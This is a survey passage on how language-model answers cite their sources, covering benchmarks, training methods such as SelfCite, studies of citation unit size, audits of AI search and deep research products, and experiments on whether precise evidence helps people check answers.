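Qiu, Han and Huang (*SURE-RAG*, 2026) measured how much worse a checker performs when it judges passages one at a time. They built 4,026 examples from HotpotQA's multi-article questions. Some examples include all the necessary facts, and others lack one of them, include only related or irrelevant text, or pair the original evidence with an altered answer. The checker chooses among FEVER's three verdicts.

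Qiu and colleagues tested a small verifier that scored each passage separately. It reached a macro-F1 of 0.65 when they averaged its scores and 0.59 when they kept only the highest. The same type of model reached 0.89 when it read all the passages as one text. Their own method, which passes several summaries of the separate scores, such as the strongest support and the amount of disagreement, to a simple classifier, reached 0.90, or 0.91 after calibration.

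That method also used retrieval scores derived from how the dataset was built. Without them, its score fell to 0.84, below that of the model that read everything together. It also transferred poorly to HaluBench, whose examples are more natural. Its F1 for detecting bad answers there was 0.33, compared with 0.74 for GPT-4o. The gap between separate and joint reading is the more useful result, although it too comes from constructed examples.

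*VeriCite* (Qian, Fan and colleagues, 2025) checks citations before the user sees the answer. A language model drafts an answer with citations, and an entailment model removes any statement that its cited passages do not jointly entail. The language model then answers the question again from each useful passage separately, and the entailment model removes unsupported statements from these answers too. The language model merges the remaining statements and their citations into the final answer. Because each later answer draws on a single passage, statements that need two can come only from the draft. Qian and colleagues report that citations improved with five open models and that answers stayed about as correct.

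### Sentences in LongBench-Cite

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *LongCite*, objected that fixed-length passages often begin or end mid-sentence, and that readers still have to find the evidence inside them. Their benchmark, LongBench-Cite, has 1,000 questions in English and Chinese about long documents. The software numbers every sentence in the document. The model divides its answer into statements and follows each with sentence numbers or ranges, such as 6–8.

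GPT-4o scores the citations. Recall uses the same 1, 0.5 and 0 scale as TREC's support judgments, but all the text cited for a statement is judged together. A statement without citations gets 1 if it is only a transition or summary, and 0 otherwise. Precision is the share of citations that support at least part of the statement, and a range of consecutive sentences counts as one citation. Zhang and colleagues also report the average citation length to identify systems that cite very long passages.

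They compared these scores with human judgments of 1,064 statements. The kappa was 0.54 for recall and 0.66 for precision, compared with 0.25 and 0.15 for ALCE's entailment model on the same data. GPT-4o was generally stricter than the human judges, because the cited sentences often contained pronouns or phrases such as "our method" that made sense only with the rest of the document. SciFact's context-dependent rationales cause the same problem.

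GPT-4o had a citation F1 of 65.6, and its citations averaged 220 tokens, or about six sentences. Its answer correctness fell from 78.2 to 69.4 when it had to cite, while Claude 3 Sonnet's fell by less than a point.

To train smaller models to cite sentences, Zhang and colleagues generated examples automatically:

1. A language model, GLM-4, reads a long document and writes a question and an answer.
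2. A search step finds 128-token chunks of the document related to each sentence of the answer. GLM-4 then cites the chunks that support each statement.
3. GLM-4 reads each cited chunk together with its neighbours and picks out the complete sentences that support the statement.
4. A filter discards answers in which fewer than 20% of the statements have citations.

This produced 44,600 examples. An eight-billion-parameter model trained on them, LongCite-8B, reached an F1 of 72.0 with citations of only 85 tokens on average.

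Zhang and colleagues also compared sentences with 128-token chunks directly, using GLM-4 and four ways of producing citations:

| How GLM-4 produced the citations | F1 with chunks | F1 with sentences | Average length of sentence citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the whole document, then answered and cited together | 51.6 | 65.4 | 169 tokens |
| Read only retrieved text, then answered and cited together | 72.5 | 79.1 | 48 tokens |
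| Answered first, then looked for citations in the whole document | 47.3 | 57.3 | 147 tokens |
| Answered first, then looked for citations in retrieved text | 63.8 | 62.8 | 48 tokens |

Sentence numbering did better in three of the four comparisons. In two of these, the model joined sentences into citations longer than a chunk, so the advantage there came from choosing where a citation starts and stops, not from citing less text. In the second row, sentence numbering gave shorter and better citations but worse answers. GLM-4's correctness was 79% of its level without citations, compared with 87% with chunks, probably because isolated sentences gave it less context.

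### Training a model on its own citations

*SelfCite* (Chuang, Cohen-Wang et al., 2025) improved sentence citations further without any new labels. It deletes text from the document and measures how the probability of the model's own statement changes. If a citation is good, deleting the cited sentences should make the statement much less likely, and keeping only those sentences should leave it about as likely as before.

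Let r be the statement, C the whole document and E the cited sentences. The reward is

(log p(r | C) − log p(r | C without E)) + (log p(r | E) − log p(r | C))

The first bracket measures how necessary the cited sentences are, and the second how sufficient they are. The terms for the whole document cancel, which leaves

reward = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C without E)

Suppose a statement has a probability of 0.50 given the whole document, 0.05 without the cited sentences and 0.40 with only those sentences. The reward is log(0.40/0.05), or about 2.1. If the citation missed one of two necessary sentences, the statement would be less likely given the cited text alone, so the reward would be lower.

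Chuang and colleagues started from LongCite-8B and used the reward in two ways:

1. The model writes an answer. For each statement it then samples ten alternative citations, of which about five are distinct on average.
2. The software computes the reward for each alternative and keeps the best one. It excludes citations of more than 384 tokens unless they consist of a single sentence.
3. For training, the researchers repeat this on 2,000 pairs of documents and questions. Each pair yields two copies of the same answer, one with the original citations and one with the improved ones.
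4. The model trains to prefer the improved copy, so that it can cite better without the sampling step.

The improved citations tended to be slightly longer, which could teach a model just to cite more. To prevent that, the researchers added random nearby sentences to the shorter citations until both versions cited the same number of sentences. Training with this balancing raised F1 on HotpotQA from 64.1 to 71.5, while training without it lowered F1 to 60.5 and lengthened citations to 153 tokens.

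| Version of LongCite-8B | Citation F1 | Average citation length |
|---|---|---|
| Before SelfCite | 73.8 | 83.5 tokens |
| Choosing the best of ten | 77.5 | 93.4 tokens |
| After training | 77.9 | 105.7 tokens |
| After training, choosing the best of ten | 79.1 | 94.7 tokens |

Answer correctness hardly changed with training (69.6 before and 69.8 after). Anthropic's commercial citation feature, running on the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 81.3 on the same benchmark. Most of its lead came from one Chinese dataset.

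The reward measures which text the model relied on, which may not be the text that supports the statement. If a model misreads a sentence and writes something false, deleting that sentence may make the false statement less likely, so the citation can earn a high reward. If a document states a fact twice and the model cites only one of the two sentences, the other keeps the statement likely after the deletion, so the formula favours citing both, although either one is minimal sufficient evidence. A separate judge that checks support measured the F1 gains, so the method helped on average despite these flaws.

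### What current citation interfaces point to

Anthropic's *Citations*, the documentation for the Claude feature, describes sentences as the default unit. The software splits plain text and PDFs into sentences, and Claude can cite one sentence or several consecutive ones. Anthropic says Claude will not cite anything smaller than a sentence. Developers who want different units can supply their own blocks of text, which the software does not split further. Every citation includes the quoted text and its location, which is a range of characters for plain text, a page number for PDFs and a block number for custom content. Someone checking a PDF citation therefore has the exact words but must find them on the page. Claude also reads a document's title but cannot cite it, so a quotation that depends on the title lacks context it needs, as some of FEVER's evidence does.

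OpenAI's file search cites a whole file, giving its ID, its name and an index. Replying to axelrothing in *How to handle file citations with the new Responses API?*, an OpenAI engineer confirmed that the index marks where the citation belongs in the answer, so it doesn't help a reader find the evidence within the file. According to OpenAI's *File search*, the response omits the retrieved passages unless a developer requests them. Developers can build more precise citations themselves, and OpenAI, in a separate guide, tells them to start by defining the units that the model may cite.

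### The Johns Hopkins experiment on unit size

ALCE and LongBench-Cite each fix the citation unit in advance, whereas *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, Johns Hopkins University, 2026) varies it. The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-OSS-20B, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-OSS-120B the complete source document, divided into numbered blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 consecutive sentences. All four models answered the 585 English questions from LongBench-Cite, using the same prompt and adding citations in the same pass. They produced 60,976 statements in total.

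One of their examples shows how citing single sentences can leave out needed evidence. Several consecutive sentences establish a family relationship, but only one of them names the person, Alberic III. With single-sentence units, the model answered correctly but cited only the sentence with the name, which does not state the relationship. With a paragraph as the unit, one citation covered both the name and the relationship.

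Larger blocks are more likely to contain the evidence because they contain more text. To control for this, Wang and colleagues grouped statements by the total number of sentences they cited and compared unit sizes only within a group. Llama-70B statements that cited 16 to 31 sentences averaged 19.1 cited sentences with two-sentence units and 19.0 with four-sentence units. Another language model, Qwen3-Next-80B, judged the citations and agreed exactly with human F1 scores on 81% of 200 sampled statements.

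The table gives Llama-70B's citation F1 for that group. Single-sentence units are missing because the model rarely listed 16 or more separate sentences.

| Questions | 2 sentences | 4 sentences | 8 sentences | 16 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (facts from several articles) | 0.315 | 0.602 | 0.565 | 0.459 |
| LongBench-Chat (varied user questions) | 0.129 | 0.485 | 0.482 | 0.443 |
| GovReport (summaries of government reports) | 0.653 | 0.826 | 0.879 | 0.901 |
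| MultiFieldQA (facts from one document) | 0.494 | 0.795 | 0.775 | 0.821 |
| Average | 0.398 | 0.677 | 0.675 | 0.656 |

Most of the gain came from increasing the block size from two to four sentences, and the average then stayed nearly flat. The best size depended on the task. Summaries of reports, which draw on long continuous passages, did best with 16-sentence blocks. HotpotQA answers combine separate facts, and larger blocks added irrelevant text around each fact.

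The table below makes the same comparison for all four models. Each cell gives the F1 with the smallest unit tested in that group, then the best F1 and the unit size that produced it.

| Model | 4–7 sentences cited | 8–15 sentences cited | 16–31 sentences cited | 32–63 sentences cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 0.461, 0.564 (4) | 0.375, 0.625 (4) | 0.536, 0.548 (8) | 0.448, 0.636 (16) |
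| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.563, 0.725 (4) | 0.451, 0.686 (8) | 0.551, 0.738 (16) | 0.612, 0.849 (8) |
| Llama-70B | 0.507, 0.687 (4) | 0.372, 0.667 (8) | 0.398, 0.677 (4) | 0.495, 0.688 (32) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.508, 0.751 (4) | 0.497, 0.756 (8) | 0.393, 0.773 (8) | 0.718, 0.751 (16) |

The smallest unit was never the best. The best size was four or eight sentences in 12 of the 16 cases, and the median gain over the smallest unit was 40%.

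Answer correctness changed much less. Over all statements, moving from single-sentence citations to each model's best citation size changed correctness by between −2.3% (Llama-8B) and +4.4% (GPT-OSS-120B). Some groups showed larger drops. For Llama-8B statements citing 16 to 31 sentences, correctness was 0.817 with two-sentence units and 0.634 with eight-sentence units. These group figures are less reliable because correctness is scored for a whole answer, and one answer's statements can fall into several groups.

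Unit size also changed the ranking of the models. In the group citing 16 to 31 sentences, Llama-8B beat GPT-OSS-120B by 0.536 to 0.393 with two-sentence units, but lost by 0.547 to 0.694 with four-sentence units. GPT-OSS-120B ranked last of the four models with two-sentence units and first with 16-sentence units. A benchmark that uses only one unit size can therefore favour one model over another.

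### How much of the gain comes from the scoring

Citation precision counts a block as correct if any part of it is relevant, which favours large blocks. Suppose a model cites eight consecutive sentences, and only the third, fourth and fifth are relevant. Those three sentences together fully support the statement, so recall is 1 whether the citation unit is a sentence or a larger block.

| Unit size | Relevant units | Precision | F1 |
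|---|---|---|---|
| 1 sentence | 3 of 8 | 0.375 | 0.545 |
| 2 sentences | 2 of 4 | 0.5 | 0.667 |
| 4 sentences | 2 of 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 sentences | 1 of 1 | 1 | 1 |

F1 nearly doubled without any change to the cited text. Precision in the experiment also rose, from 0.31 with two-sentence units to 0.85 with 16-sentence units for GPT-OSS-120B statements citing 16 to 31 sentences.

Wang and colleagues reply that recall cannot be inflated in this way, because the judge reads all the cited text together. Recall peaked below the largest available size in 15 of the 16 cases, so the models found less of the evidence when the blocks got very large. This is good evidence against very large blocks, but it doesn't show that single sentences are too small. In 9 of the 16 cases, recall was highest with units of one or two sentences, so the further rise in F1 up to the best size must have come from precision,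 which favours large units. The case for larger units is stronger for the two biggest models when they cited 16 to 31 sentences, because recall then peaked with units of four sentences for Llama-70B and eight for GPT-OSS-120B.

The grouping also limits which unit sizes could perform best. A statement that cites four to seven sentences cannot cite an eight-sentence block, so four was the largest possible unit in that group. In 9 of the 16 cases, the best size was the largest one possible. A measure that always rewarded larger units would produce the same result, so only the other seven cases show a peak at an intermediate size.

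Statements that cite the same amount of text can also differ in how hard they are to support. With single-sentence units, a simple fact that rests on one sentence gets a one-sentence citation. Wang and colleagues left such citations out of the main comparison because larger units cannot produce them, so the comparison omits sentence citations where they work best. With eight-sentence units, the same fact cites one block and falls in the group citing 8 to 15 sentences. There it is compared with statements for which the model listed eight or more single sentences, and these are probably harder to support. For Llama-70B, that group contains 1,077 statements from eight-sentence units and 339 from single sentences.

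The averages are also uncertain. Llama-70B's average of 0.398 has a 95% interval of 0.220 to 0.614, and its average of 0.677 has an interval of 0.543 to 0.819. The intervals are wide because they reflect variation among only four datasets. They overlap, but the improvement from two to four sentences appeared in every dataset, which makes it more believable than the overlap suggests.

The averages weight each dataset equally, although LongBench-Chat supplies only 35 of the 585 questions. This affects the claim that large models lose the most from small units. In the group citing 16 to 31 sentences, Llama-8B gained just 2.2%, mainly because its LongBench-Chat score fell from 0.545 with two-sentence units to 0.194 with four. Averaged over the other three datasets, Llama-8B's F1 rises 25%, from 0.533 to 0.665, and Llama-70B's rises 52%. Larger models still gain more, but unit size also affects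 the small model.

The researchers also picked the best sizes in the tables after seeing the scores. To test whether this explained the gain, they chose the best size for each dataset on half of the questions and applied it to the other half. Averaged over the four models, F1 was 23% higher than with single sentences, and the chosen sizes captured about 73% of the gain that the best possible choice would have given. The gain is therefore unlikely to be due only to choosing sizes in hindsight. But the test did not equalize the amount of cited text across sizes, so larger units could also score higher by covering more of the document.

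Zhang and colleagues' comparison suggests the opposite, although their 128-token chunks held about three or four sentences, close to the size that did well in the Johns Hopkins experiments. One reason may be that their chunks could split a sentence, while Wang and colleagues' blocks never do. Another may be that LongBench-Cite counts a range of consecutive sentences as one citation, whereas Wang and colleagues' formula counts each sentence separately. A model that cites sentences 6–8, of which two are relevant, gets a precision of 1 under the first rule and 0.67 under the second. Numbering sentences and letting the model cite ranges, as Anthropic does, may therefore keep much of the benefit of paragraphs without fixing their boundaries. Testing this would require scoring ranges and fixed blocks by the number of relevant words they contain.

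Every model in the experiment received the complete document, so the results do not include retrieval errors, and a search that returns isolated sentences might lose more context than this setup shows. Wang and colleagues also didn't measure how long people take to check a citation or how often they reach the right verdict. They argue that sentence citations can also be hard to check, because models that cited 8 to 15 single sentences per statement chose relevant ones only 30% to 39% of the time. Their impression from annotating their 200 samples was that they often had to read beyond citations of one or two sentences, while with blocks of 16 or more, most of the work was finding the relevant part.

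## Audits of citations in deployed search and research tools

In Wang and colleagues' experiment, every citation pointed to a place within a document the researchers had supplied. Search and research products find their own sources on the web, and most of their citations link to a whole page. To audit such a product, researchers collect its answers and judge whether the linked pages support them.

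### The first AI search engines

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, put 1,450 queries to each of four products in early 2023: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat. The queries included old Google searches, new Reddit questions and essay topics from an Oxford entrance exam. Human annotators compared the answers with the cited pages, using two measures:

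- Citation recall is the share of statements about the world that their cited pages, taken together, fully support. Every such statement needs a source, even "The Pope is Catholic."
- Citation precision is the share of citations that support their statement. A page that supports only part of a statement counts if the cited pages jointly support all of it and no single page does.

If an answer cites both riots pages and the county page for the Rodney King claim, ALCE's precision measure counts the two riots pages as irrelevant. The rule for partial support avoids this fault.

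One of their examples is an answer about the James Webb Space Telescope. Its first sentence has no citation. Its second credits Webb with the first direct picture of an exoplanet and with a picture of the Pillars of Creation, a star-forming region. That sentence cites a NASA page and a CNN page. The NASA page reports that researchers used Webb to confirm an exoplanet exists, not that they photographed one, and the CNN page covers only the Pillars of Creation. The third sentence cites a page that fully supports it. One of the three sentences is fully supported, so recall is 33%, and one of the three citations counts toward precision, which is also 33%.

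Across the four products, citation recall averaged 51.5% and citation precision 74.5%. Precision was lower for answers that annotators rated more useful (r = −0.96). Liu and colleagues suspect this is because text copied from a web page is easy to support with a citation but often doesn't address the question.

### Comparing what is cited with what gives support

Two years later, Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, automated this kind of audit and extended it to deep research agents, which run many searches and write a long report. Their method has five steps:

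1. Browser scripts put 303 questions to each product and save the answers, citations and links. Of these questions, 168 are on debated topics and 135 come from experts in various fields.
2. A language model splits each answer into statements and marks the ones relevant to the question.
3. The software builds a citation matrix C, with a row for each statement and a column for each source. A cell is 1 if the statement cites the source and 0 otherwise.
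4. The software downloads the full text of each page. A language model then fills in a support matrix S of the same shape, where a cell is 1 if the page supports the statement.
5. The software compares the two matrices cell by cell.

citation accuracy = (cells that are 1 in both C and S) / (cells that are 1 in C)

citation thoroughness = (cells that are 1 in both C and S) / (cells that are 1 in S)

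In their worked example, an answer has seven statements and five sources. Across all pairs of a statement and a source, the source supports the statement in ten. The answer makes seven citations, four of which match a supporting pair, so accuracy is 4/7 (57%) and thoroughness is 4/10 (40%). The matrices also show two kinds of failure. Statement 3 cites two sources, but none of the five supports it. Statement 6 cites the wrong source, but another source on the list supports it, so changing the citation would fix the error.

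The next table gives the results for August 2025. An unsupported statement is a relevant statement that none of the listed sources supports.

| System | Citations per statement | Citation accuracy | Citation thoroughness | Unsupported statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 1.4 | 79.1% | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| YouChat deep research | 0.8 | 72.3% | 83.5% | 74.6% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 0.3 | 62.1% | 13.2% | 90.2% |
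| Perplexity deep research | 0.2 | 58.0% | 9.1% | 97.5% |
| Gemini deep research | 0.2 | 50.3% | 27.1% | 53.6% |
| GPT-5 web search | 0.4 | 31.4% | 17.9% | 58.9% |

The ordinary search modes of Bing Chat, You.com and Perplexity had citation accuracies of 40% to 68%. Venkit and colleagues summarise the range across systems as 40% to 80%, but GPT-5's web search scored 31.4%. They give Gemini's accuracy as 40.3% in their text and 50.3% in their table.

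GPT-5's deep research, the best system, has a citation accuracy of 79.1%. Its reports average about 142 statements and 200 citations, so about 40 citations per report are wrong. YouChat cites most of the support that exists among its sources, but three quarters of its relevant statements have no support in those sources.

Perplexity's deep research answers contain about six citations each, so at 58% accuracy three or four should be accurate. Yet the unsupported rate implies that, on average, fewer than one relevant statement per answer has any support. These figures are hard to reconcile unless most of the accurate citations belong to statements that the model had marked as irrelevant. The judge also considers one page at a time, so a statement that needs two pages to support it, like the Rodney King claim, counts as unsupported even if the answer cites both.

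### Relevant pages that do not support the claim

Because Venkit and colleagues check each statement against a full page, their method can't show why a citation fails. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) scores each citation in three ways. Link Works tests whether the page opens, Relevant Content whether it is on the same topic as the claim, and Fact Check whether it supports the claim's specific facts, such as numbers and dates.

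They ran 14 models in their own research agent. Their table lists each model's success rate, which is the share of questions for which it produced a report with valid citations. They describe a set of 130 questions, but success rates such as 83.3% and 96.7% are impossible with 130 questions and would fit 30 per model.

| Model | Success rate | Link Works | Relevant Content | Fact Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
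| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.0% | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.3% | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0% | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.3% | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.3% | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 100.0% | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7% | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| Pixtral Large | 16.7% | 100.0% | 64.9% | 51.4% |
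| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.0% | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 100.0% | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30.0% | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% |
| OSS-120B | 40.0% | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

Link Works and Relevant Content are document-level measures. A judge can usually tell a page's topic from its opening, and Onweller and colleagues gave the relevance judge only the first 5,000 characters. Fact Check depends on a particular passage, which may be anywhere on the page. GPT-5 Mini had the widest gap between relevance and support, at 48.5 points, followed by GPT-5.4 at 46. Almost all of GPT-5.4's links led to a page on the right topic, but fewer than half of its citations passed Fact Check. A reader who only skimmed a relevant page that lacked the needed support would probably still trust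 the citation.

In *From Fluent to Verifiable*, Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) trace this gap to how search tools find pages. Many tools represent texts as vectors and retrieve those closest to the query. For the claim "Treatment X reduces symptom Y," a study that found a benefit, a study that found none and a study of an unrelated mechanism can all rank highly because they mention the treatment and the symptom. In one of their examples, the chemistry agent ChemCrow planned correct syntheses but attributed the reaction conditions to papers that used different catalysts or starting materials.

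Onweller and colleagues also varied the maximum number of tool calls, which are actions such as running a web search. Fact Check scores fell as the limit rose:

| Model | 2 calls | 10 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 100 | 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78.6% | 45.9% | 43.0% | 38.0% | 35.5% | 37.2% | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.0% | 74.4% | 69.2% | 61.2% | 61.7% | 58.7% | 57.9% |

The average drop was 42 points, while Link Works and Relevant Content stayed above 92% throughout. Onweller and colleagues think models confuse facts from different pages when they have more pages to combine. Longer searches may also lead to more specific claims, which are harder to support.

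The direction of the effect is clear for both models, but its size is uncertain. The tables for this test omit citation counts. Opus 4.6 also scored lower in the main benchmark (54.2%) than at any depth in this test, so the two tests must have differed in something besides depth.

### Google's AI Overviews

AI Overviews are machine-written answers that Google shows above its search results. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) collected them for trending searches in March and April 2026 and split them into 98,020 individual claims. The cited pages did not support 11.0% of the claims. About 4% conflicted with the pages, and 7% did not appear in the text the researchers could retrieve.

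*Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, September 2026) examined citations in overviews responding to 3,611 health questions. A classifier judged that the cited pages supported 47.1% of the cited statements, or 56.7% after the researchers corrected for its errors. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims without a citation. When a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head, the overview said to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages advised.

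Oumi, the developer of that classifier, judged whole answers and reports that about half of the overviews it examined contained facts that the cited sources did not support. According to the news site The Decoder, the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support rose from 37% with Gemini 2 to 56% with Gemini 3, although the answers became more accurate.

| Auditor | Unit of output | Checked against | Not fully supported |
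|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Single claim | All the pages cited in the overview | 11.0% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Statement with a citation | The pages cited for that statement | 43.3%, corrected |
| Oumi | Whole overview | The linked pages | About half |

Much of the disagreement could come from the units the audits used. If an overview cites the wrong page for a claim but cites a page that supports it elsewhere, Xu and colleagues count the claim as supported, while Agnoli and colleagues count it as unsupported. Xu and colleagues' overviews had about 13 claims each. If 11% of claims lacked support at random, 78% of overviews would have at least one unsupported claim, so Oumi's figure doesn't contradict theirs. The questions differed too, and health questions may be harder to answer from the cited pages.

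Agnoli and colleagues also graded the overviews against criteria written by physicians. The overviews earned 54.2% of the points for accuracy and 21.6% of the points for completeness. Accuracy was unrelated to how well the cited pages supported the statements, since an overview can cite a page that doesn't support a correct statement or repeat an error from a page it cites.

### Tracing an error to one agent

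Audits of finished answers don't show which step produced a bad citation. In many deep research systems, searcher agents summarise web pages, researcher agents write notes from the summaries, and an orchestrator agent assembles the report. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (August 2026), Hirsch, Wan and colleagues traced errors through three such open-source systems, MS-Agent, TrajectoryKit and Nvidia's AI-Q.

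An auditor must first decide which sources belong to which sentence. Suppose a paragraph has three sentences and ends with a single citation to a page that supports all three. Liu and colleagues counted a citation only for the sentence containing it, so recall would be 1/3. Onweller and colleagues' software applies a citation at the end of a passage to the uncited sentences before it, so all three sentences would pass.

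Hirsch and colleagues chose a rule to fit the format of each agent's output:

- If the text has citation markers, a language model decides which of them cover each sentence. They can be in the sentence itself, elsewhere in its paragraph or section, or in an earlier section.
- If a note lists its sources separately, every sentence inherits the whole list. In TrajectoryKit, where researchers' notes have no markers, each sentence inherits every page that the researcher agent found.
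- If the text is a verbatim extract, its source is the page it came from.

The inherited lists are deliberately inclusive, which can hide a citation error because a sentence gets credit for a page that its author never used for it.

The method then compares each sentence with the input the agent received. If the input doesn't support the sentence, the error is a hallucination. If only uncited text in the input supports it, the agent relied on uncited input. If the supporting text had citations, the agent may have dropped them all or kept too few. When a sentence passes, the method moves back to the agent that wrote the supporting text and repeats the test until it finds an error or reaches an original page.

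| System | Citation recall of final reports | Errors introduced by the orchestrator | Hallucinations among the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 58.7% | 84.7% | About 31% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | 52.6% | About 11% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 100% | 95% |

Most errors in AI-Q and MS-Agent were citation mistakes about information the agent had. MS-Agent sometimes cited its own internal notes, which mean nothing to a reader. TrajectoryKit runs entirely on one small model, and its orchestrator often attached an invented statistic to a real source. Hirsch and colleagues attribute the difference between the systems to the strength of their models, but they didn't test the same system with different models.

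In one AI-Q error, a search tool summarised articles about a new US Space Force office and added that the office would share tracking data with NASA and allied partners, which none of the articles stated. A researcher agent repeated this claim and attached links to the articles. The orchestrator summarised the researcher's note correctly and kept the links. The final report therefore cited real, relevant articles for an unsupported claim, and a check of the orchestrator alone would have found nothing wrong.

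Agents that worked from one document at a time had error rates of 0.9% to 14.9%, while AI-Q's search summaries, which each combine several pages, had errors in 62.0% of sampled sentences. Hirsch and colleagues therefore replaced the researchers' notes in AI-Q with raw extracts from the cited pages. Citation recall rose from 64.5% to 69.7% and precision from 87.6% to 94.1%, with no loss of report quality. Telling the orchestrator not to use uncited information raised recall about as much. The standard errors for recall are three to four points, so a gain of five points is promising but not certain.

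### Limits of citation audits

Web pages can change after a product cites them. Xu and colleagues found that some weather pages had changed before they could check them, so a claim that was supported when Google wrote it could look wrong. Hirsch and colleagues avoided this problem by using the page text saved in each system's log, but auditors of commercial products rarely have such logs.

Audits can't check every cited page. Venkit and colleagues excluded about 15% of the links in their audit because they led to paywalls or missing pages. Agnoli and colleagues excluded a statement if its readable pages didn't support it and another cited page was unavailable, but kept it if a readable page did support it. This rule can exclude unsupported statements but not those found to be supported, so it probably raises the support rate.

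The auditors' choice of questions also affects the results. Google showed an overview for 96.4% of the health questions but only 13.7% of the trending searches, so the two audits cover different uses of the same product. Many of Venkit and colleagues' questions are deliberately slanted, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" Neither their scores nor Agnoli and colleagues' measure the error rate for everyday searches.

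An audit may not test the product that people use. Southern's *OpenAI's API Only Partly Matched ChatGPT's Citations, Paper Finds* (2026) describes a test of whether OpenAI's programming interface can stand in for ChatGPT. The two agreed more often on which sites to cite than on the exact pages. Onweller and colleagues' scores have a similar limit, because the researchers ran the models in a research agent they had built themselves.

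Finally, most of the judges are language models, whose errors can distort hallucination rates. Liu and colleagues used human judges throughout, but in the later audits people checked only small samples. Venkit and colleagues' judge had a correlation of 0.62 with human labels on 100 checks. Agnoli and colleagues' classifier agreed with people on 81 of 100 statements, and in 16 of the 19 disagreements it rejected a statement that people accepted. Hirsch and colleagues' method matched the human label for 38 of 50 sentences. Errors of this size matter more for ranking products a few points apart than for the widest gaps, such as GPT-5.4's 46 points between relevance and support.

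## Whether precise evidence helps people check answers

Audits measure how often citations fail, but not how often readers notice. The usual argument for pointing readers to specific sentences is that checking takes less effort, so more people will do it. Several studies have tested this by timing people as they checked answers and recording which errors they caught.

### Paragraphs, full articles and explanations

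Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to check answers that a language model had extracted from three news articles about threatened animals. Each article had five answers, such as the study's location or main finding, and about 30% were wrong. One group could open the full article as a PDF, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and a third saw a language model's explanation.

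| | Full article | Three paragraphs | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgment | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught (calculated) | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| Right answers accepted (calculated) | 91% | 84% | 98% |

The paragraphs saved 28% of the time, and the differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant. The last two rows follow from the published averages. If 30% of answers are wrong, the share of wrong answers caught is

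0.5 + (accuracy − acceptance) / 0.6

which for the explanation group is 0.5 + (0.808 − 0.865) / 0.6, or about 0.40. That group accepted nearly everything, which costs little overall accuracy when 70% of the answers are right. The paragraph group erred slightly in the other direction and rejected more right answers than the article group did.

Explanations also raised people's trust in the AI that produced the answers, from 4.1 to 5.4 on a seven-point scale, but people trusted the explanations themselves no more than other participants trusted the article or the paragraphs. The design probably exaggerated the harm, because the prompt told the model to justify each answer, right or wrong, while participants read that a different AI would check the answer.

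For single facts, such as a location, the type of evidence made no significant difference to accuracy. For lists and summaries, people given the full article were significantly more accurate than people given explanations. They were also more accurate than people given paragraphs, but that difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.08). People given paragraphs accepted fewer of these complex answers than people given the article, perhaps because the paragraphs did not contain enough to confirm them. For example, a list of threats to an animal may draw on several parts of an article, and three paragraphs can easily miss one.

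Some of the errors were easier to spot than real ones would be. The researchers had a model write plausible wrong answers, and in one of them a Scottish study was set in Alberta, Canada. They also excluded articles for which participants had barely opened the evidence, so the results describe people who looked at it.

### Explanations beside the evidence

An earlier study, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), compared explanations from ChatGPT with retrieved passages. People followed wrong explanations so readily that they did worse than people who saw no evidence. Showing passages and explanations together was no better than showing passages alone.

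Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) found a different result in *Show me the evidence*, where two evidence documents were one click away on the same page as the AI's verdict. Their 208 participants each judged eight claims and chose between using the verdict and doing more research. Some also saw an explanation of the verdict or of the AI's uncertainty. People accepted wrong verdicts 39.5% of the time with verdict explanations, 32.1% with uncertainty explanations and 35.5% with neither, but these differences were not significant. Unlike participants in the CSIRO study, where the explanation replaced the source text, they could compare the explanation with the source.

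People opened less of the evidence when they were given an explanation. Without one, 83% opened all the evidence, compared with 55% and 57% in the two explanation groups. Even so, 64% of all participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. Warren and colleagues contrast this with *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), in which people clicked on a linked source only 22% to 28% of the time. Easy access to the evidence probably explains part of the difference, but the tasks also differed. In *Search Engines in an AI Era* (2024), 14 of 21 users of AI answer engines complained of the extra work of checking answers.

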